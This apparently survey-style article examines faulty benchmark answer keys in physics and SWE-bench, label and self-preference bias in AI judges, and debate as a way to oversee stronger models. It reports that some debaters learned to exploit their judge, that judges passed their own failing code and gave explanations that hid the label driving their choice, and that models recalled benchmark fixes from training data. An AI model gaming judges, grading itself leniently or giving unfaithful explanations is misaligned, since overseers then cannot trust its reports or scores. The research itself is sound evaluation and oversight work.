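The right answer takes a few lines. Changing the observer's motion multiplies 1 − cos θ for any pair of stars by one factor for each star in the pair. In the expression

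(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)],

each star occurs once above and once below the line, so the factors cancel and every observer gets the same value. For the first observer all the angles are equal and the value is 1. For the second, therefore, the fraction in the question equals (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. GPT-5.6 Sol had given this answer. The author of the question had set up the algebra correctly and slipped in the final arithmetic.

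Other questions have no right answer. One from PRISM-Physics, another of the six benchmarks in the study, asks how long an electron took to reach a detector. The answer in the key is 33 nanoseconds, but the question gives neither a speed nor a distance.

Even with a correct key, a grader can reject correct answers. PHYBench, whose exercises reach Physics Olympiad level, uses a program that compares the form of each answer with that of the reference answer. The program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6·P/18, which is equal to it. Reviewers traced 40 of the model's 56 rejected answers on PHYBench to this kind of error.

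After the audit, Ansari and colleagues retested the models. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the three benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt covers research-level problems from most areas of physics.

| Benchmark | Number of questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
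| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

In the first row, the scores before and after the audit cover very different sets of questions, because the researchers dropped the 86 defective ones. The original score of 47.3% corresponds to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If none of those were on dropped questions, the model would score 95.5/116, or about 82%, even if no answer or reference answer changed. So the whole increase to 78.7% could come from dropping questions. Dropping them is legitimate if they were defective, but the higher score isn't evidence that they were.

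Auditing only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also biases its score upwards. Defective questions stayed in and counted as successes if the model had matched a wrong key or guessed an unstated assumption. This puts other models at a disadvantage, because the audit removed defective questions that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, even when Fable 5 had matched the key, but kept those that only Fable 5 missed. The two models were 0.3 points apart before the audit and 3 points apart after it, and the selection may explain some of the change.

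CMT-Benchmark is better evidence. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered, and were asked to sketch their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found defects in 30 questions, repaired 29 and excluded one. The models therefore faced nearly the same questions before and after the repairs, and the same type of grader scored them. GPT-5.6 Sol still gained 26 points. The repairs add assumptions that the original questions left out, which may make some questions a little easier, though Ansari and colleagues tried to preserve the task.

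CritPt is harder to interpret. Its official answers are not public, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves and used their own solutions as the key. On the 56 problems they covered, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% before any repairs to the questions. Its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Even if the model had failed all 14 of the other problems, that would be only about 40% on these 56. Most of the difference must therefore come from the evaluation, which might mean the official answers, the way the official grader compares them, or the tools the model could use. Nobody has compared the reviewers' answers with the official ones, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

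The models still make mistakes of their own. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. GPT-5.6 Sol found all three (48, 16 and 128) in each of four attempts, but added their reciprocals instead.

### Experts who corrected their own solutions

An expert who wrote a question is well placed to judge whether a model's objection to it holds. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. It requires numerical answers to avoid arguments over whether two formulas are equivalent, and the values are hard to guess.

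At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several mistakes. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. With internet access, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The intended solution involves some play on the wording.

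The same key was much more useful for judging a weaker model. GLM 5.3, an open model, solved 21 of the 50 problems, so nearly all of its disagreements with the specialists were its own errors and would have given a specialist little reason to recheck a solution. All but one of Astra's disagreements came from errors in the key. This is close to the last row of the table for a key that is right 95% of the time, although Chandra and colleagues do not give the exact number of corrected solutions.

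Here, too, disagreement led people to recheck the answers. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help with their solutions, so the answer key may still contain errors that Astra also makes.

### Tests that reject working code

Benchmarks for programming usually replace the reference answer with tests. Running the tests checks the code itself, but someone decided what the tests should require. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a user's report of a problem and the code as it was before the developers fixed it. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees, including the ones the developers added with their fix and older ones that check that nothing else has broken.

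SWE-bench grades code with tests that developers wrote to confirm their own solutions, so a different valid solution may fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the unfair tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers, each of whom had passed a qualifying test, review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the task description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 from any reviewer was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI removed 68% of them. It kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's success rate rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

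SWE-bench Verified had gone through a stricter approval than most benchmarks, but the approval still missed serious faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team confirmed every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the developers' own solution, and in 18.8% they covered features that the description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

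One of the tasks comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user had complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted labels such as "a : String". Pylint's developers fixed this partly by writing a new function, which they named `get_annotation`. The user's report doesn't contain that name because the function didn't exist yet.

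Suppose a model solves the task but names its new function `read_type_hint`, or adds the feature to an existing function. The diagrams now show the types, as the user asked. But the developers' test file begins by importing `get_annotation` from pyreverse. No function has that name, so Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests, and the grader records a failure without having checked the diagrams. The three developers who approved the task in 2024 could have found this problem by comparing one line of the test file with the report. Since the task was included in the set, none of them can have rated it as a serious fault.

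A model can pass reliably only if it has learned what the developers wrote. This sometimes happens, because the projects and their fixes are public and end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option named `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the project in question, had added an option of that name in about version 4.1. Tests like these reward a model for reproducing the developers' answer rather than for solving the problem.

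The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500. Without such recall, a model that solved every sound task and failed those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer one with longer tasks. Later in 2026 it audited Pro and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher judged their findings. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, identified 249. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

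By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must be passing some of the broken ones, amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. One reason may be that the models recall the answers. Another is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. So a faulty key can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it, and a developer can't tell from the score alone which error is larger.

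### Who checks the auditors

Unlike the original reviewers, the auditors used models' failures to decide where to look. This makes sense because when a strong model disagrees with the answer key, the key is often wrong. The auditors could also compare the key with a specific rival answer. In 2024, developers checking whether a test was unfair had to imagine a valid program that it would reject, whereas the engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro could look at programs it had actually rejected. The auditors also spent more effort on each question. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could approve a question without working through it, while the CritPt reviewers had to solve every problem because they had no official answers.

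More reviewers will report more faults even if they are no more careful, and some of those faults will not be real. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound tasks, and one objection is enough to remove a task. Three reviewers would then remove 14% of sound tasks, and six would remove 26%. It therefore matters that a separate team confirmed the objections to SWE-bench Verified.

But experts approved the corrected key too. The students who reviewed the physics questions knew which answer was the reference answer and which was the model's. They also saw a preliminary review by an AI system, which may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and disagreed on 24, which another student then decided. In 11 of those cases they disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was at fault, but in 13 they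 disagreed about whether it was the question or the model.

Those 13 disputes make up more than half of the cases in which either student blamed the model. The final count has only 8 model errors, so both students can have blamed it on at most 8 questions. Even if all 13 disputes should have gone against the model, there would be at most 21 model errors out of 98. The main finding, that most of the rejections were not the model's fault, would still hold, but the exact figure of 8 depends on whom the researchers trusted to break the ties.

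A few changes would make such an audit depend less on trust. Reviewers could solve each problem themselves before seeing the model's answer and the reference answer, in random order and without source labels. The researchers could include some questions on which the two answers had agreed, and others whose reference answer they had deliberately falsified. Counting how many of the falsified answers the reviewers catch would measure how well they detect errors, which no one had measured for the original approvals.

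## AI judges that are told, or can guess, who wrote an answer

When an AI judge only compares answers with a reference answer, its preferences can have little effect on the verdict. Many AI judges have no reference answer, but developers still use their verdicts to rank models and train new ones. The judge, or a model from the same family, often wrote one of the answers.

Suppose a judge gives its own answers higher scores than other models' answers. It may be responding to a source label, it may recognise its own way of writing, or its answers may simply be better. As a rough model, the score is a sum:

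score = leniency + quality + S + L.

Leniency is how generously the judge scores all answers. Self-preference, S, is the bonus the judge gives its own answers over equally good answers from others. L is the bonus it gives answers labeled as its own, whether or not it wrote them.

When answers are truthfully labeled, the gap between how a judge rates its own answers and how it rates others' is the sum of the difference in quality, the judge's preference for its own answers even without labels (S), and the effect of the labels (L). More data of the same kind can't separate the three. An experimenter can measure L by showing the judge the same answer under different labels, so that only the label changes. Measuring S requires blind evaluation of equally good answers. To establish their quality, the experimenter has to check the answers or at least get verdicts from judges that wrote none of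 them.

### The same work under two labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues used a task in which judges couldn't recognise a model by its writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked the 20 sentences that would make the best story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

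In the first experiment, the judges weren't told which model had made each selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher. But nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. After adjusting for how well each model's selections did overall and how lenient each judge was, Chae and colleagues found that judges scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher. That average excludes two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

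With all ten judges included, the advantage was 0.18 points. When the analysis allowed the effect to differ between judges, the average was not significant even with all ten, but the effect varied between judges by around half a point. Some judges may well favour their own selections while others do the reverse.

For the second experiment, the researchers paired 40 of each judge's selections with selections by other models. The judge's blind ratings of the two selections in a pair had to be within 0.25 points overall and within one point on each quality. The judge then rated every selection again, one at a time, with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were false. The table gives the average scores.

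| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moves the score by about 0.43 points, whoever made the selection, while changing who made it under the same label moves the score by 0.01 or 0.02, well within the margin of error. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other label. Compared with their blind ratings, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was.

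The lack of an authorship effect is weaker evidence against self-preference than it looks, because the researchers matched the pairs on the judge's own blind ratings. If a judge had overrated its own selections in the blind round, those selections would have been paired with better ones from other models, and the two would still have scored about the same. The near-zero figure mainly shows that the matching worked, as the researchers intended, and their evidence against self-preference comes from the blind experiment.

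They then repeated the label experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The true author again made no measurable difference.

### Names with reputations

A label that names a model also carries that model's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for ten titles. Each model then picked the best of the three posts for each title. The models did this without labels, with true labels, and with two sets of swapped labels.

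Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time when it judged blind, 60% when the posts were correctly labelled and 18.5% when the same posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time when it judged blind, but only 11.3% when they were correctly labelled. A judge's preference for its own name can't explain Gemini's drop. All three judges tended to favour posts labelled "Claude" and mark down posts labelled "Gemini".

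Votes for the best post shifted by up to 50 percentage points, while separate ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness shifted by at most 12. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 posts. The votes also exaggerate the effect on any one post, because all the labels changed together and a post could lose votes only because a competing post got a better name.

People use AI judges to find out which model writes better. A judge that gives a post credit for Claude's name feeds Claude's existing reputation back into the ranking, where it looks like a new result. This is true even when the credit is reasonable. If Claude does write better posts on average, a judge that is unsure about a post could reasonably use Bayes' rule to give it some credit for the name.

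### When the label is "human"

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) compared AI judges with people on the same material. They took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote a plain version of the incident in the same 30 styles. For each style, the evaluators saw the two versions side by side and chose the one that matched the style better.

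In the first experiment, 556 people and 13 AI models compared passages by GPT-4 and Queneau. Some evaluations were blind, some had true labels and some had swapped labels, with GPT-4's passage presented as Queneau's and vice versa. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages that all 14 had written, again beside Queneau's. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written passage, in percent.

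| Evaluators | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| 13 AI models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| 14 AI models, passages by all 14 | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 25.8 |

The 13 models chose Queneau and GPT-4 about equally often without labels, but chose Queneau 70% of the time with true labels. All 13 favoured the "human" label more strongly than the human participants did on average. The last column combines two effects, because swapping the labels both removes an unfavourable label from the AI's passage and adds a favourable one.

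The first labels also named a famous author, but the results were similar with neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and with a comparison between "an award-winning AI" and "a human". Haverals and Martin suspect that the models learned the bias from text that criticises AI writing and from RLHF, which treats human judgement as the standard. They did not test either explanation.

One of the 30 styles is the lipogram, which leaves out a chosen letter, here e, so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. The translation of Queneau's passage never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version contains it nine times. The AI judges chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time under true labels and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. Among people, the same change in labels lowered the share from 39% to 18%. Only about 30 people judged this passage in each condition, so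 their shift may be partly chance, but they clearly didn't excuse the broken rule because of the label. A label should have little effect on a judge that reliably checks for the letter. The AI judges could have checked but evidently didn't do so reliably, and one praised GPT-4's version for leaving the letter out.

These results are compatible with those of Chae and colleagues, whose judges rated work labelled as their own above work labelled as another model's. That study compared only AI labels. When one of the labels is "human", judges usually favour the work with that label.

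### Explanations that leave the label out

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers could catch a biased judge by reading its explanations. Six older judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a short reason for each choice. After each pair in the prompt, the researchers stated who had supposedly written each text, and they then swapped the two statements.

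On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 6 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled "human" and the other "language model" than when the labels were swapped. On the stories, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 45 for Gemma 3 27B. Calling the author an expert had more effect than calling the author human. The judges mentioned the supposed source in at most 2% of their explanations.

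The explanations did mention some labels. When the researchers described one author as educated and the other as uneducated, Qwen3 235B mentioned this in 76% of its explanations on factual questions. On stories, it mentioned this in only 13%, even though the "educated" label shifted its choices by 74 points. So when an explanation doesn't mention a label, the label may still have influenced the choice.

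Judges in the literary study explained their choices by pointing to the writing, even when the choice depended on the label. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of verdicts in which one model had judged the same two passages under true and under swapped labels. Swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of the pairs, and the stated reasons usually reversed as well. Judges praised the Cockney spelling in Queneau's passage as deep commitment to the accent when the labels were true, but called it "caricatured" and "nearly incomprehensible" when they were swapped. Each explanation sounds reasonable when read alone, so the label's effect is only visible when the two verdicts are compared.

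### Smaller averages in newer judges

The largest effects above come from models that are at least a year old. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026 with a much subtler label, the filename. He gave each model four of his own unpublished texts and asked it to mark the quality of the writing out of ten. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document from Claude" or "Document from Sergey". Each model marked each combination of text and filename 152 times.

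When the filename named an AI model, the average mark was 0.09 points lower from Sol, 0.20 lower from Argon and 0.12 higher from Sonnet than when the filename was neutral or contained Popov's first name. None of the three showed a large preference for its own family's name.

Some effects on single texts were much bigger than the averages. Compared with its rivals' names, Claude's name lowered the mark Sonnet gave a book chapter by 0.56 points and raised the mark it gave an exam answer by 0.75. Across the four texts, the effects nearly cancelled out, averaging −0.10. The effect also depended on how the judge received the text. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, Claude's name raised the mark by 0.69 points when the text came through one service, made no difference when Popov pasted it in through another, and lowered it by 0.28 when he uploaded it as a file. A developer who finds no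 label effect in one setup therefore can't assume there is none in another.

### Judges that prefer their own answers without a label

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models judge news summaries without labels and found that the models preferred their own. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggested that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. But there is no answer key for which of two summaries is better, so the models may have preferred their own because those were better.

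Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without labels showing who wrote which. Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges. They chose their own answers more often, usually correctly. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, it was right about 97% of the time.

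That figure is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge's own answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 pairs. If the judge always chose its own answer without reading either, it would be right 96% of the time. The informative cases are the other 40, in which the judge's answer is wrong and its rival's is right. In such cases, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. The stronger models tended to do this more than the weaker ones, though their answers were wrong less often.

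Even that doesn't establish self-preference. The judge had answered all these questions wrong itself, and a judge that can't solve a problem may not be able to recognise a correct solution either. If it picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and would choose anyone else's wrong answer just as often.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. On questions the judge had got wrong, they measured how much probability it assigned to its own wrong answer when the alternative was correct. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference as self-preference. They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. The table shows some of the results.

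| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own wrong answer | Difference from another model's wrong answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |

The first row shows a rerun of part of the 2024 study, where "wrong" means that GPT-5 judged the summary to be the worse one. GPT-4 was more lenient toward other models' worse summaries than toward its own, so the original evidence for self-preference disappears.

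Averaged over the other three studies, the control explained 89.6% of the measured bias. In some cases it explained more than 100%, because the judge favoured the other model's wrong answer. Counting those cases as 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Most of what earlier studies had called self-preference was therefore a general difficulty in judging hard questions.

But the average covers many small judges with no self-preference and a few large ones with quite a lot. Qwen2.5 72B was about 20 points more likely to choose a wrong answer if it was its own, in both mathematics and general knowledge. The mathematics figure comes from only 20 questions but is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Because the answers matched in those cases, only the reasoning and the way it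 was written could explain the judge's preference for its own.

### Grading against criteria a program can verify

Judges could do better if they had less to decide. In rubric-based grading, a judge answers yes or no to one criterion at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. Twelve models answered the prompts and then graded one another's answers and their own. For each judge, the researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

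ratio = share of its own failures that it passed / share of unrelated models' failures that it passed.

If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failed answers and 4% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models has a ratio of 1.

On instructions such as the one about commas, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges had ratios above 1 by clearly more than chance. On code, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. The two Claude models had ratios of 1.7 and 1.8, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had 6, and GPT-5 had 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The two shares compared in its ratio may therefore both be small, but the code it passed despite a failed test was disproportionately its own.

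GPT-5's failures may be unusually hard to spot, because models that program well make subtler mistakes. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. Among the programs that were hardest to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still 14. gpt-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1, so difficulty may account for much of its original ratio.

This control is looser than the one Roytburg and colleagues used, because programs in the same group can still differ a lot. It also doesn't show why a judge is lenient with its own work. A model that misread the task when it wrote the program may misread it again when it grades, and would then pass the same mistake in another model's code. Still, the result shows that objective criteria aren't enough to make judges grade themselves fairly.

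On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, GPT-5 gave its own replies about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of five AI judges did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 extra points. Four or five points could change how leading models rank. But no doctor graded these replies, so if GPT-5 recognized real merits that the panel missed, the extra points it gave for them would also count as bias.

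### Why hiding a label does not hide style

Removing labels takes little effort and eliminates the label effect. In the literary study, the 13 models chose GPT-4's passages 30% of the time with labels and 49% without them. The developer has to check for labels in filenames and other data around the text as well as in the prompt. Even without labels, a judge can still recognise who wrote an answer by its vocabulary and phrasing.

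Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise who wrote the answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, explained their choices and then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. A judge was more likely to choose its own wrong answer if it could also recognize that answer as its own (correlation 0.63).

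The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters found the altered answers just as good as the originals. The judges recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong ones less often. The synonyms had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the judges probably chose their own wrong answers less often mainly because they recognised them less often.

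The bias grew when Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. Without a difference in style to distinguish the answers, the judges attributed to themselves the one they agreed with, and preferred it. A judge that misread the passage when answering the question will probably misread it the same way when grading, so the wrong answer will look right to it.

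A further experiment separated style from agreement by pairing the judge's chosen option with the rival's explanation, and the rival's correct option with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker ones became less likely to. So among stronger judges, the style of an explanation can outweigh their own earlier answer.

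Hiding the author's name from a judge can remove the name's influence, and disguising the text can reduce the influence of style. Neither helps with mistakes that the judge and the author share. When a model judges its own answer, its approval adds little evidence that the answer is right beyond the fact that the model wrote it, because the verdict and the answer are not conditionally independent given the correct answer.

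### Reasoning, other judges and reference answers

Chen and colleagues compared judges that gave a verdict at once, judges that first wrote a short chain of reasoning, and models trained to reason at length. In mathematics and general knowledge, the more the judges reasoned, the less often they chose their own wrong answers.

When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to judges that reasoned first, reasoning no longer consistently reduced self-preference. Self-preference fell in some cases but rose in several Qwen models, and it mostly rose on general knowledge. Pombal and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on instructions that a program can verify. These findings can all be true, because reasoning may help a judge spot wrong answers in general, including its own, without making it fairer about the ones it misses.

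Using a judge from another model family removes the direct conflict of interest. Pombal and colleagues also tried a majority vote of five judges from different families. The vote was at least as accurate as any of its members and less biased, but some self-preference remained. Dropping the criteria on which the judges disagreed most reduced the bias further. If a developer averages the judges' scores instead, a five-point bonus from one of the five raises the average by only one point.

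Judges from different companies can still be related. Many open models were trained on answers that GPT models wrote or ranked, and Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. A panel also cannot cancel a bias that all its members share. All 13 models in the first literary experiment favoured the passage labelled "human", so a panel of them would have favoured it too. The developer has to hide the labels to prevent this kind of shared bias.

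A correct reference answer should help most with shared mistakes, because a judge that has the right result no longer needs to trust its own. None of these experiments gave the same judges a reference answer to measure how much self-preference it removes. The coding results suggest that it won't always be enough. In that experiment, the judge could see a correct standard for each criterion, a test that the program had to pass, but it still had to work out what the program would do. GPT-5 sometimes got this wrong, and it was far more likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program itself. The researchers identified these errors by running the tests, which would also have prevented them.

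## Debates in which models defer to whoever made the argument

A judge can listen to two models debate a question even when no test can settle it. The inventors of this method designed it so that the judge need not trust either model. Researchers also use the word "debate" for a discussion among several models without a judge. Nothing in that setup prevents a model from giving in just because another one disagrees, and many do.

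### A judge who need not trust either side

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

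One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168, and has to say how many fall in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 170, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice has to divide it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge can catch the false claim by checking a few additions and testing that one number. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time.

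In experiments, the debaters are usually copies of one model, and the experimenters assign the sides. Which copy is speaking is then no evidence of which side is right, so the judge can learn only from the content of the arguments.

The judge does have to trust the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. In their small experiment, two agents argued about which digit an image showed and revealed a few of its pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

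### What a "verified" quote verifies

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question but not the story. Because language models can invent evidence, a program searched the story for the exact words of each quote and marked the quote as verified or unverified. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotes.

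A quote marked as verified appears in the story, but it may not prove the debater's claim. Suppose a debater argues that a captain is innocent and quotes the line "I never opened the airlock". The program would verify the line even if the captain confesses two pages later, and the other debater would have to find the confession. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

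Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is right half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer, in percent.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 |
| One adviser | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

When the researchers made the models more persuasive, judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with a single adviser. A single adviser who argues persuasively for the wrong answer has no opponent to bring up the quote that refutes it.

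Some of debate's lead probably comes from the judge simply seeing both cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment that tested several alternatives to debate, the strongest of which was showing the judge separate arguments from two advisers.

These results are from 2024, with models now far behind the best, and they depend on the quotation program. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the real story couldn't tell.

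### Debates without a hidden text

The debaters in that experiment had an advantage only because they could read the story. A more realistic worry is a model that knows more than its judge but cannot prove it with a quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, for example about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Neither had a private text or a quotation tool.

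In a study by Carro and colleagues, people chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. With a single adviser, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate figures are consistent with a group of 92 people. For a group that small, the improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but their own test gives no evidence that the rise was more than chance.

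AI judges knew much more at the start and gained less. In one setup, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance.

Other recent results are also mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate worked better than a single adviser or the answer alone when a weak judge had to label a stronger model's answers for training. According to the survey by Carro and colleagues, one research group found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Another found that training with debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward. In a third experiment, training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

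*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. A weak judge may find an agreed solution easier to follow than a debate between two skilled opponents. But the advisers may agree because they share a mistake, and a judge who accepts their consensus without following the steps is still judging the answer by its source.

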